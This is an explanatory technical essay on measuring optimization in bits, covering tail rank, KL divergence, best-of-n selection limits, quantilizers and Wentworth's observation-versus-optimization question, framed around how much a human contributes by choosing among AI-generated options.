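# Measuring the bits of optimization a human supplies by choosing among AI-generated options

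## What does it mean to measure optimization in bits?

Optimization means making an outcome better than it would otherwise have been, as an engineer does with an engine or natural selection has done with birds' wings. Some people who work on the theory of advanced AI measure it in bits, the unit engineers use for information, so that they can compare very different kinds of contribution. For example, people often have an AI system propose several options and then pick one, and bits can be used to compare how much the person and the AI each contributed to the result. By the usual calculation, the person contributes little. Picking one of k options adds at most log2 k bits, which is 2 bits for four options, while the AI is credited with many more for finding those four in an enormous space of possibilities.

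In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern added up the information that went into one illustration he had made with Midjourney, an image generator he used to produce four samples at a time. He counted less than 2 bits for each round of picking the best of four, so five to ten rounds came to less than 20 bits. He treated all his figures as upper bounds because anyone who knew his taste could have predicted some of his choices.

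A bit is one halving of the possibilities. Suppose a coin lies in one of eight boxes. Asking whether it is in the left-hand four leaves four boxes, a second question leaves two, and a third leaves one, so finding the coin takes 3 bits. In general, narrowing N equally likely possibilities down to one takes log2 N halvings, where log2 N is the power to which 2 must be raised to get N. Ten halvings narrow 1,024 possibilities to one, and twenty narrow 1,048,576 to one, so "one in a million" comes to about 20 bits (19.93). The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set this as an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, asking how many objects twenty yes-or-no questions can tell apart.

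Logarithms are useful here because they let us add bits instead of multiplying probabilities. If one requirement rules out all but a quarter of the candidates and an independent one rules out all but an eighth of the remainder, one candidate in 32 survives, which is 2 bits plus 3 bits, or 5 bits. Logarithms also make very large numbers manageable. Ashby imagined a search for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he put at about one in 10^73. A machine testing a million atoms a second would need more than 10^57 centuries. A searcher who could ask which half contains the atom once a second would finish in just over four minutes, because 10^73 is only about 243 halvings. However, differences in bits look smaller than they are. A 20-bit result sounds only a little more impressive than a 16-bit one, but it is sixteen times less likely to happen by chance.

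### From Ashby to Yudkowsky

The word "bit" first appeared in print in 1948, in Claude Shannon's founding paper on communication theory, and Shannon credited it to John Tukey of Bell Labs, according to History of Information's *Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication"*. Ashby applied the unit to choosing and designing. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable things in a set, or the logarithm of that number, so a pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. He described selection as a fall in variety, which can happen in stages whose bits add up. A 2-bit selection followed by a 3-bit one provides 5 bits, so singling out one card from the pack takes at least 0.7 bits more. Different selectors can carry out the stages. In one of his examples, a husband rules out every car costing £1,000 or more and his wife chooses among the rest. In another, the wife narrows the choice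 to two models and spins a coin to decide between them.

Ashby also set a puzzle that closely resembles the modern comparison between a person and an AI. How much design goes into a penny stamp? Specifying the stamp as 15,000 printed dots, each at one of ten intensities, takes about 49,800 bits, but specifying it as the Queen's choice from three forms submitted to her takes 1.6 bits. Ashby asked his readers to explain the disagreement. His own text suggests an answer, since he insisted that the measure applies to the narrowing of a stated set of possibilities and never to the finished object by itself. The two figures differ because one measures selection from all possible patterns of dots and the other measures selection from three forms.

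This count doesn't depend on whether the result is any good. Someone who keeps the worst card in the pack has performed exactly as much selection as someone who keeps the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, took quality into account in his essay *Optimization* (2008), where he wanted to quantify the power of a mind, or of anything that behaves like one. He began with a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways of arranging the car's atoms would give a vehicle at all, and most of those that would are worse than the Corolla from the driver's point of view. The Corolla is far from the best possible car, but its designers still had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that are at least as good.

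Yudkowsky's measure turns the size of that target into a number. Take the outcome that the process reached. Collect every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher, find what share of all the possibilities these make up, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the share:

tail rank of x = −log2 (probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

The name "tail rank" fits because the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved form the upper tail of the distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such proposals, gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, and 2/8 is two halvings, so the tail rank is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0.

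The calculation needs two inputs, both of which Yudkowsky named a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The first is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed, for a particular person, specification or system. The second is a measure over the outcomes, which in the simplest case counts them equally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a default probability distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. We can call this the "reference distribution", meaning the probabilities of outcomes without the optimization being measured. Each bit of optimization then corresponds to one halving of the probability, under the reference distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

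The number of bits depends heavily on both the preference ordering and the default distribution. In the example with eight outcomes, reversing the ordering makes the second-best outcome the second worst and reduces its tail rank from 2 bits to 0.19. If the ordering stays the same but the two best outcomes together would have come about half the time anyway, reaching the second-best outcome is worth 1 bit. A figure in bits therefore has no definite meaning until someone states whose preferences it uses and what default it assumes. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that anybody has a principled way to choose the default, an objection that applies most strongly to the figure for an AI's search. The measure also fails when preferences are cyclic. If A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the outcomes can't be ranked, so there is no upper tail to measure. Yudkowsky declined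 to count movement around such a cycle as optimization.

Even with both inputs settled, tail rank depends only on the outcome. Two programs that reach the same design get the same score, though one may have tried every candidate in turn and the other gone straight to the answer. One commenter on *Optimization* observed that exhaustive search will usually score highest if the number of trials is ignored. Yudkowsky distinguished optimization from intelligence, which he suggested measuring by dividing the bits by the resources used, so he did not consider this a defect.

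A more awkward omission is the size of the improvement. With three outcomes, the second best scores the same 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using numerical utilities instead of a ranking. It bases the score on the fraction of the default expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability to the list lowers the zero point and can bring the number of bits arbitrarily close to zero. The review ends without a satisfactory replacement.

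Tail rank also counts luck, because it scores the outcome, and a random pick is sometimes a good one. Someone who picks at random from four options is equally likely to get the best (2 bits), the second best (1 bit), the third (0.42 bits) or the worst (0 bits), and so averages 0.85 bits without optimizing at all. An error of that size hardly matters when measuring an AI's search worth 16 bits, but it is a large fraction of a human choice worth at most 2.

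### KL divergence

One way to avoid crediting luck is to compare probabilities before and after the selection and leave single outcomes out of it. The standard tool for this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short. For each outcome, divide its probability after selection by its probability before, and take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability after selection:

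KL(after ‖ before) = sum over outcomes of after(x) × log2 [after(x) / before(x)]

Suppose half of a system's drafts pass a certain test, but nine in ten pass among those an editor chooses to publish. The probability of passing has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, a log-ratio of 0.85, and the probability of failing has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, a log-ratio of −2.32. The average, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. An editor who published only passing drafts would score exactly 1 bit, because this rules out half of the system's drafts. An editor who chose drafts by tossing a coin would score zero, because the probabilities would not change.

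Cook (2017), in *Why is Kullback-Leibler divergence not a distance?*, lists several interpretations of the divergence, including the information gained in going from a prior distribution to a posterior one. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* also describes it as the extra surprise to expect from the data if one believes the wrong distribution. In the example, a reader who still thought the editor was passing half the drafts at random would be 0.53 bits more surprised per draft, on average, than a reader who knew the true rate. The divergence is never negative, and Cook emphasises that it is asymmetric. Swapping "before" and "after" in the example gives 0.74 bits. To measure selection, we average over the outcomes after selection.

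KL divergence and tail rank often agree. Suppose a process confines the outcome to the best 1/8 of the possibilities without changing their relative probabilities. Each remaining outcome becomes eight times as probable as before, so every log-ratio is 3 and the KL divergence, which is their average, is 3 bits. The process also guarantees a tail rank of at least 3 bits. But KL divergence doesn't depend on a preference ordering. A process that confined the outcome to the *worst* eighth would also have a divergence of 3 bits, even though its outcomes would have a tail rank of almost zero under the same preferences.

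### Sixteen bits against two

This example compares the two contributions. Suppose twenty binary choices, such as a folding or rigid arm and a metal or plastic shade, completely describe a desk lamp. There are then 2^20 (1,048,576) possible designs. A customer writes a specification for a generator, an AI system that produces options. The generator searches every design and finds the 16 that best satisfy the specification, all equally well. It shows the customer four of these, and the customer picks one.

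Take as the reference distribution a blind draw in which every design is equally likely. The chance that such a draw would satisfy the specification as well as the generator did is 16 in 1,048,576, which is 1 in 65,536, or sixteen halvings. The generator therefore earns 16 search bits, the credit for the quality of its menu. (The tie matters to the arithmetic. Had the specification put the 16 designs in strict order, the top one would have had a tail rank of 20 bits and the last of them 16.)

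When a customer chooses from a menu of four designs, a random pick would match his favourite one time in four, so choosing the favourite is worth 2 selection bits. Choosing his second favourite is worth 1 bit, because a random pick would do at least as well half the time. If he likes all four equally, any choice is worth 0 bits. A short proof shows that, under certain conditions, a choice from four options can be worth at most 2 bits.

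| Stage | Designs before | Designs after | Halvings | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator searches by the specification | 1,048,576 | 16 | 16 | 16 search bits |
| Generator draws up the menu | 16 | 4 | 2 | none, if it draws at random |
| Customer picks | 4 | 1 | 2 | at most 2 selection bits |

The halvings add up to 20, as Ashby's rule requires when a process ends with a single design. If the generator chose at random which four of its 16 finds to display, nobody gets credit for the two halvings in that step. Chance made the selection, as with Ashby's coin, and narrowed the field without improving it by anyone's standard.

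On these figures the generator supplied 16 of the 18 credited bits, or 89 per cent. People conclude from such calculations that the AI did nearly all the optimization and the human contributed little. That would be discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a person in charge by having the AI propose and the person choose. The problem would get worse as searches grew, because a search ten bits deeper covers about a thousand times as many designs, while the person still chooses from only four.

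The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear that 16 and 2 are amounts of the same thing. The 16 search bits use the specification's ordering and are measured against a blind draw from a million designs. The 2 selection bits are measured against a blind draw from the menu the generator had already prepared. They also have to use a different ordering, the customer's own taste, because the four lamps are equally good by the specification. Ashby's stamp also had two figures, 49,800 bits and 1.6, and it would be strange to conclude from them that the Queen deserved only a thirty-thousandth of the credit for choosing it.

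## Why is picking one of k options said to add at most log2 k bits?

When a choice is compared with a blind pick from the menu, as in the example of the customer choosing a lamp, every option makes up at least 1/k of the menu, so no choice can have a tail rank above log2 k. But the customer would have got the same 2 bits for picking the least bad of four dreadful lamps.

Usually, though, we want to know whether picking got him a better lamp than he would have had by accepting the first one. For that, we have to use the generator's own distribution as the reference, meaning the probability of each output when the generator produces a single option. A limit of log2 k also holds here, but it takes a short proof.

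### The factor-k inequality

A generator makes k independent draws from its distribution P. A selector (a person or a program) looks at the draws and keeps one. Let A be any set of outcomes, such as the lamps the customer would love, the lamps that would catch fire, or one particular design. P(A) is the chance that a single draw falls in A.

1. The selector can keep something from A only if at least one of the k draws fell in A.
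2. Each draw misses A with probability 1 − P(A), so all of them miss with probability (1 − P(A))^k, and at least one lands in A with probability 1 − (1 − P(A))^k.
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is k × P(A).

Putting these together:

P(the pick is in A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))^k ≤ k × P(A)

Choosing among k options can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most k, which is log2 k doublings, or log2 k bits. This limit holds however good the selector's judgement is, because the selector can choose only from the options that turned up.

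The two bounds are nearly equal for rare outcomes and move apart as outcomes become more common. With four draws, the chance of getting at least one from the generator's best 1 per cent is 3.94 per cent, almost four times the chance with one draw. For the best quarter the chance is 68 per cent, a factor of 2.73 or 1.45 bits. For the best half it is 94 per cent, a factor of less than two, because a probability of one half can at most double.

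Always keeping the highest-scoring of n draws is called best-of-n sampling. *BOND* (2024), which presents a method for training a language model to imitate the results of best-of-n, derives an exact formula for the probability of an output after selection. It is the output's original probability times two factors. The first is the share of outputs that score no higher, raised to the power n − 1, which is at most 1. The second is a sum of n terms, each at most 1. Selection therefore multiplies an output's probability by at most n.

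The formula also gives the probability of selecting the worst output, which happens only if all n samples are that output. If the generator produces it one time in ten, best-of-four selects it one time in 10,000. Choosing among four options can therefore make a bad outcome much rarer, but it can make a good one at most four times as common.

Because picking one of k options adds at most log2 k bits, each further bit requires twice as many options. *Selection has a quality ceiling* applies this to recruitment. Testing every person on Earth would supply fewer than 34 bits, which a list of independent requirements soon uses up. Training someone in two skills, by contrast, takes roughly the sum of the time needed for each.

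Yudkowsky had used a similar count for natural selection in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and two survive, one child in eight survives, which allows at most 3 bits. In general, keeping m of k options allows at most log2(k/m) bits. He put the usual figure for mammals lower, at about 1 bit per generation, because the fittest don't always survive. He also argued that the human genome could hold at most about 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but he acknowledges in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that computer simulations did not support this argument. The limit on a single pick follows from simple probability, but extending it to a population that breeds for thousands of generations takes further assumptions.

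### Three values for the same pick

"The bits of a pick" can refer to the upper bound of log2 k, the KL divergence between the generator's distribution before and after the selection, or the average improvement in tail rank. The differences between these values are large when there are few options.

An output's quantile u is the share of the generator's outputs that the selector considers worse. If there are no ties, the quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All k draws fall below u with probability u^k, so the best of them has probability density k × u^(k−1), as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives. With four draws the density is 4u³, so outputs at the very top become four times as common as in a single draw, and those at the median become half as common. Everything below about the 63rd percentile becomes rarer.

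The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, weighted by the density itself. Natural logarithms make the algebra easier, and they give an answer in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. The average of ln(k × u^(k−1)) is ln k plus k − 1 times the average of ln u, which is −1/k. So:

KL divergence of best-of-k = ln k − (k − 1)/k nats

This is less than ln k because reaching ln k would require the pick to fall in the top 1/k of the generator's outputs every time. The best of four random draws, for example, falls in the top quarter only 68 per cent of the time.

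For the improvement in tail rank, note that an output at quantile u has a share 1 − u of outputs at least as good as it, and so a tail rank of −ln(1 − u) nats. Averaging this over the best of k draws and integrating by parts gives:

mean tail rank = ∫ −ln(1 − u) × k × u^(k−1) du = ∫ (1 − u^k)/(1 − u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The last fraction equals 1 + u + u² + … + u^(k−1). Its terms integrate to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the mean tail rank is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k nats. But a single draw, with no choosing at all, already has a mean tail rank of 1 nat. Subtracting that leaves what the picking added:

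mean gain in tail rank = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k nats

The second option on the menu therefore adds half a nat, the third adds a third of a nat and the tenth adds a tenth. In bits, the three measures come to:

| Options (k) | Ceiling, log2 k | KL divergence of best-of-k | Mean gain in tail rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 3.43 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 | 9.39 |

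As the number of options k grows, the KL divergence approaches 1.44 bits below the upper bound of log2 k, and the mean gain approaches 0.61 bits below it. Neither difference matters much with a thousand options, but with four, the KL divergence is less than half the upper bound.

The right figure depends on the claim. The ceiling suits claims that a person can't have contributed more than a certain amount. KL divergence measures how far the pick changed the distribution, whether or not it improved it. The mean gain seems the most natural choice for comparison with an AI's search bits, because search bits are themselves a tail rank. By that measure, a careful choice among four options adds about 1.5 bits.

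A single impressive outcome is weak evidence of anyone's skill, because a random draw can also score highly. One random draw scores 1.44 bits on average, which is the nat we subtracted. (The average was 0.85 in the earlier example because there were only four possible outcomes.) A random draw scores at least 3 bits one time in eight and at least 10 bits one time in 1,024. The best of four draws has an average tail rank of 3.01 bits. This exceeds the ceiling of 2 because the ceiling limits only how much selection can add, and 1.44 of those bits would have come without any selection. To show that a selector contributed something, we need the average over many picks, or at least a record of how many draws there were.

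Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe the benefit without logarithms, as a win rate. Suppose the best of four options is compared with one new draw from the same generator. Each of the five draws is equally likely to be the best, and four of them were among the original options, so the chosen option should win 80 per cent of the time. With n options the rate is n/(n + 1), or 94 per cent for sixteen, and they prove that no generator allows a higher rate.

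All of this assumes that the selector reliably finds the best option, but people often don't. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a procedure that can model an unreliable selector. The procedure chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its score, and a "temperature" setting controls how steeply. At low temperatures it approaches ordinary best-of-n, and at high temperatures it picks almost uniformly at random.

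In a simpler case, an unreliable judge picks the better of two options three times in four, however close they are. This judge can multiply any probability by at most 1.5, or 0.58 bits. The mean gain in tail rank is 0.36 bits, half of what a perfect judge would get, and the KL divergence is 0.06 bits rather than 0.28.

### When the KL formula is too high

Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, after researchers had used it as the exact value for several years. The derivation above assumed no ties, so that every draw had its own quantile, but a language model has a limited number of possible outputs and may produce the same one twice. A second copy of the best output gives the selector nothing extra to choose from.

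Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin for which heads is better than tails. The best of n tosses is heads unless every toss comes up tails, so heads is almost certain after a few tosses. Its probability can at most double, from 1/2 to 1, so the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit. The divergence is 0.66 bits with four tosses, where the formula gives 0.92, and 1 bit with 1,024 tosses, where the formula gives 8.56.

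The formula's error depends on how often the generator repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues showed that, for a menu of n options, the error is at most 2n(n − 1) nats times the probability that two draws are identical. For a menu of four, this bound is 24 nats times the probability of a repeat, which is negligible for a generator that hardly ever writes the same long essay twice. But the error grows without limit when n is much larger than one over the probability of the best output.

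They found both situations with real prompts. Using a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, they scored each response by the probability the model assigned it. When they asked for the capital of France, the formula gave 2.95 bits at about 20 samples, which was already clearly too high. Suppose the model gives its best answer 90 per cent of the time. Making that answer certain would raise its probability by a factor of 1.11, or 0.15 bits, and taking more samples could not add to that.

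In another of their examples, the divergence grows in steps. A generator has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of only one in 10,000, and the other four are about equally common. A few dozen draws are enough to find the best of the common four, which gives a divergence of about 2 bits. The divergence then stays nearly level until the number of draws approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to turn up, and it eventually reaches 13.3 bits. The formula instead gives a smooth rise. Going from 100 samples to 200 with this generator would add very little, although the ceiling would rise by one bit.

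These corrections all go in the same direction. When a generator repeats itself, the pick is worth less than the formula gives, and the log2 k ceiling remains true but becomes less informative. (Options that differ in wording but not in substance have a similar effect, which the probabilities of exact outputs don't reveal.)

### What the limit assumes

The inequality requires a fixed number of options, a single pick, and draws that the generator makes without regard to the selector.

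Suppose the generator has a record of the lamps this customer chose before. The lamps it offers will tend to suit his taste, and the one he ends up with may be far more than four times as likely as it would have been from a generator with no such record. His latest pick still adds at most 2 bits to what the informed generator would have produced by itself. The rest of the improvement came from his earlier choices, which a count of the latest pick alone would miss.

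The limit of k × P(A) holds even if the draws aren't independent, as long as each option, considered by itself, follows the generator's usual distribution. Only the middle expression in the inequality, 1 − (1 − P(A))^k, requires independence. A generator that spreads its options out can even do better than independent draws. If every menu of four contained exactly one option from each quarter of the customer's ranking, the best would always come from the top quarter, and the KL divergence and the mean gain would both equal the ceiling of 2 bits. Independent draws fall short of 2 bits because some menus contain two options from the top quarter and others contain none.

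Several picks in a row can add more bits than the limit for one pick. If each pick determines what the generator offers next, the factors multiply, so ten rounds of choosing from four allow a factor of up to 4^10, or 20 bits. Gwern added up his Midjourney rounds in this way. If he had chosen the best of four every time and no image repeated, ten rounds would have had a KL divergence of about 9.2 bits.

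### "None of these, try again"

People who don't like any of the options often ask for more, which increases k. Someone who rejects twenty menus of four and picks from the twenty-first has chosen from 84 options. The ceiling is then log2 84, or about 6.4 bits, rather than the 2 bits you get by counting only the last menu.

But 84 isn't quite the right number either, because the customer didn't plan to look at 84 options and stopped when he saw something he liked. For that kind of search, the inequality holds with the expected number of draws in place of k. The chance that the final choice falls in A is at most the expected number of draws that fall in A, which equals P(A) times the expected number of draws.

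Beirami and colleagues analyse the purest version, rewind-and-repeat, in which the selector looks at one output at a time and accepts the first that meets a set standard. If a share w of the generator's outputs meet the standard, the search takes 1/w draws on average. Every acceptable output becomes 1/w times as likely as before and every other output becomes impossible, so the KL divergence is exactly log2(1/w). A customer who would be happy with one lamp in a thousand supplies about 10 bits, but has to look at about a thousand lamps, or 250 menus of four.

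The value of w is usually unknown, but the length of the search gives an estimate of the bits. If the selector accepts the Mth draw, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) nats, or zero if he accepts the first. Beirami and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average, though it can be far off for a single search. For instance, accepting the fourth draw gives 2.64 bits, which is more than log2 4 = 2 bits.

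Holding out for a good option (rewind-and-repeat) and choosing the best of a fixed number (best-of-n) can use about the same number of bits but produce different results. A selector who accepts only the top quarter of outputs looks at four on average, and the KL divergence is 2 bits. The accepted output beats a fresh draw 87.5 per cent of the time. Choosing the best of ten has a divergence of about 2.02 bits, and the winner beats a fresh draw 91 per cent of the time, but it takes ten draws. Best-of-n improves the output more per bit of divergence, while Beirami and colleagues note that rewind-and-repeat improves it more for a given amount of computation.

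### Quantilizers

The limit applies to harmful outcomes as much as to good ones, and Jessica Taylor used this in a proposal for safer AI agents. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarises the idea. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility can go badly wrong if its utility function leaves out something important. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected utility and chooses at random from the top 10 or 1 per cent, for example.

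A quantilizer that uses the top 10 per cent makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution, so the expected harm from its choices is at most ten times the ordinary level, provided that harm is never negative. For the top 1 per cent, the limit is a hundred times. This is the factor-k inequality with k equal to 10 or 100, and it holds even if nobody can describe the harm in advance. If one ordinary trading strategy in a million would cause a crash, the top-10-per-cent quantilizer will choose such a strategy with a probability of at most ten in a million.

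Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. A quantilizer uses the whole allowance. So does a selector who accepts the first output above a threshold, because the two procedures produce the same distribution. Best-of-n gives the same guarantee but leaves some of the allowance unused.

A person choosing from a menu gets the same protection. Suppose a generator produces a harmful but attractive plan once in a million draws. Someone who chooses from four options and picks such a plan whenever one appears would adopt one at most four times in a million.

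The guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. If each of six decisions can make an action up to ten times as likely, together they can make a particular sequence of six actions up to a million times as likely, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The guarantee also depends heavily on the starting distribution. If a quarter of the generator's plans are harmful, a limit of four times that rate allows every chosen plan to be harmful, so safety depends entirely on whether the person can recognise the harmful ones.

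## Can a pick from a short menu move the outcome by more than log2 k bits?

A pick can move the outcome by more than log2 k bits if we measure the improvement in tail rank among all possible designs. Suppose the customer has a strict ranking of all 1,048,576 lamps, and the generator shows him the best one and a median one. The best lamp has a tail rank of 20 bits. The median lamp has a tail rank of 1 bit, because half of all designs are at least as good. If he tosses a coin, he gets 10.5 bits on average. If he picks the better lamp, he gets 20 bits every time. His choice therefore gains an average of 9.5 bits over the coin toss, although log2 2 is 1.

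However, his chance of getting the best lamp has only doubled, from one half to certainty. That is a gain of 1 bit, the most the factor-k inequality allows here.

### Why the two counts disagree

The 9.5 is a difference between averages of logarithms. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the average tail rank of the outcomes it might lead to. With two options, picking the better one beats a coin toss by half the difference between their tail ranks, and only the size of the space limits that difference. If the lamp had forty binary features instead of twenty, the best design would have a tail rank of 40 bits and the pick would gain 19.5. A menu of four with the best of the original lamps and three median ones would allow a gain of 14.25 bits, compared with log2 4 = 2. But if the generator showed the customer the best and second-best lamps (20 and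 19 bits), picking the better one would gain only half a bit.

The 1 bit is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. It is the same for all of these two-option menus because a coin toss misses the best lamp half the time, whether the other lamp is the second-best or a median one.

The two counts also use different reference distributions. The tail ranks of 20 and 1 use the whole space, while the log2 k limit uses the menu or the generator's own output. If we keep the averages but use the coin toss as the reference, the best lamp has a tail rank of 1 bit because the toss gets it half the time, and the median lamp has a tail rank of 0 because the toss always does at least that well. The toss then averages 0.5 bits and the pick gets 1, so the gain is half a bit.

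The same can happen without a contrived menu. If a generator produces the best lamp half the time and a median lamp otherwise, a customer who chooses from two independent draws gets the best lamp three times in four. Measured against the whole space, his average tail rank rises from 10.5 bits for a single draw to 15.25, a gain of 4.75. Measured against the generator's own output, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. The mean gains in the previous section (1.56 bits for four options, for example) stayed below log2 k because the same distribution supplied both the options and the reference.

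Averaging was a deliberate choice. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, lists desirable properties for a measure, including that a gamble's score should be the average of its possible outcomes' scores. It also presents an alternative from Scott Garrabrant without this property. His measure scores an action by the smallest KL divergence from the default needed to achieve at least the same expected utility.

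The discrepancy remains even if we give up the average. Suppose the customer values the best lamp at 1 and every other lamp at 0. With a blind draw from the whole space as the default, Garrabrant's measure assigns 9 bits to the coin toss and 20 to the pick, so the gain is 11 bits, more than before. With the coin toss as the default, it assigns the pick exactly 1 bit.

The 9.5 bits measure how much was at stake in the choice. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, however much depends on it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to tail rank with a similar case. One button brings about the best possible world by the presser's standards, and the one next to it produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly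 more bits, yet the two buttons seem equally hard to press. The objection is a good one if the bits are meant to measure what the person contributed, because most of the first button's score depends on how somebody wired it, just as most of the customer's 20 bits depend on what the generator put on the menu.

The KL divergence between a coin toss and a deliberate pick, however, is 1 bit, and by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between their consequences can't be larger. If the pick affects the customer's eyesight, his electricity bill and the manufacturer's profits, the divergence over all of these together is still at most 1 bit.

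Even a ratio of probabilities can exceed log2 k if the reference isn't a uniformly random pick. Suppose the generator always lists the median lamp first and the best lamp second, and customers who don't look accept the first option 99 times in 100. They get the best lamp 1 time in 100, while a customer who looks always gets it, a gain of 6.6 bits from a choice between two options. If the generator shuffled the options, the inattentive customers would get the best lamp half the time, and the limit of 1 bit would hold again.

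### Wentworth's question

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether observing one bit about the world can let an agent perform more than one extra bit of optimization. He first conjectured that it can't.

He measured optimization much as engineers measure the capacity of a communication channel. The agent receives a random goal, observes some part of the world and acts. An observer then tries to infer the goal from the outcome alone. The number of bits of optimization is the average amount of information the outcome provides about the goal when the agent uses the strategy that maximizes this amount. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes on request performs 3 bits of optimization.

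The conjecture holds in simple cases. Suppose a light comes on when exactly one of two switches is up. The agent controls one switch, and a coin toss has set the other. An agent that can't see the coin-set switch can't change the odds that the light comes on, so it performs 0 bits of optimization. If it can see that switch, it can turn the light on or off as requested, which is 1 bit.

In the counterexample, the agent submits a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise the outcome is blank. Without the password, the guess succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts, so the agent performs about a billionth of a bit of optimization on average. With the password, it performs a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of optimization, and a longer message would add more with the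 same password.

A single observed bit can also have a large effect. Suppose an agent submits a 101-digit binary number, which is accepted only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. An agent that knows the hidden bit can choose the other 100 digits freely and performs 100 bits of optimization. An agent that has to guess fails half the time, so it performs about 50 bits on average.

In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) summed up the answer as "arbitrarily many" and asked what else the agent needs besides the password. The post models the world as a long string of bits that changes by fixed rules, which are reversible because the laws of physics don't destroy information at the microscopic level. The agent sets some of the bits, knows others, and tries to write a goal into a target region.

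Locks still work in such a world, but they use up "fuel", meaning bits that start in a known state and that the process scrambles. The agent also has to know the rules. The simplest lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. This takes three operations on three bits each. In a world of about a million bits, specifying each bit's location takes 20 bits, so the agent needs 180 bits of knowledge to control a single swap.

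Regular rules take far fewer bits to describe. With a more powerful operation that acts on four bits, listing the swaps for a thousand-bit message one by one takes 80,000 bits, but describing them as a loop takes about 90. dr s concluded that there is no limit on what one bit can unlock if the world is already arranged to allow it. One reader of the post objected that whoever builds a switch does most of the optimizing, by narrowing the future to two paths, and leaves only 1 bit to the person who operates it.

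The two-option menu resembles the lock in that a little information gives access to something valuable that was already there. If the generator puts the best lamp on the left or the right at random, the customer needs to observe one bit, the side it is on, to gain 9.5 bits of average tail rank.

But Wentworth's measure counts how many different outcomes the agent can bring about on request, and it ignores how good they are. The agent with the password chooses every bit of a million-bit message, so the million bits come from its action. The password only stops the lock from discarding them. The customer can only choose "left" or "right", so from a given menu of two lamps he can bring about only two outcomes, and the lamp he takes home reveals at most 1 bit about what he wanted. With k lamps, it reveals at most log2 k bits. The lock is a counterexample to Wentworth's conjecture, but it doesn't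 raise the limit on a pick from a menu.

A one-for-one rule does hold for entropy, which measures an outcome's uncertainty in bits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit a controller observes about a system adds at most one bit to the entropy reduction it could achieve without observing anything. In their simplest example, the system is a single random bit, which the controller can flip or leave alone. The controller can remove the whole bit of uncertainty if it sees the bit, but none of it otherwise.

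The lock is consistent with this theorem. Without the password the outcome is almost certain to be blank, so there is hardly any uncertainty for the password to remove. The menu obeys the one-for-one rule exactly. A customer who always takes the lamp on the left is equally likely to get either lamp, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and observing which side the best lamp is on removes it. (Like KL divergence, entropy takes no account of preferences.)

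### When search bits and selection bits add up

Search bits and selection bits are often added together, as in the total of 18 for the original lamp example. *Optimisation Measures* notes that Shannon required the information from independent events to add up and suggests a similar requirement for a sequence of optimization steps, but leaves open how to formulate it. There is a simple way to do it if we choose one target, such as "the customer gets the best lamp", and follow its probability through the whole process. Let P0 be the probability of the target under a blind draw from all designs, P1 its probability under a blind pick from the generator's menu, and P2 its probability when the customer chooses. Then:

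log2 (P2/P0) = log2 (P1/P0) + log2 (P2/P1)

The first term on the right is the search bits and the second is the selection bits. The two terms add because P1 cancels when we multiply the two ratios. The log2 k limit applies to the second term, because P1 is the probability under a blind pick.

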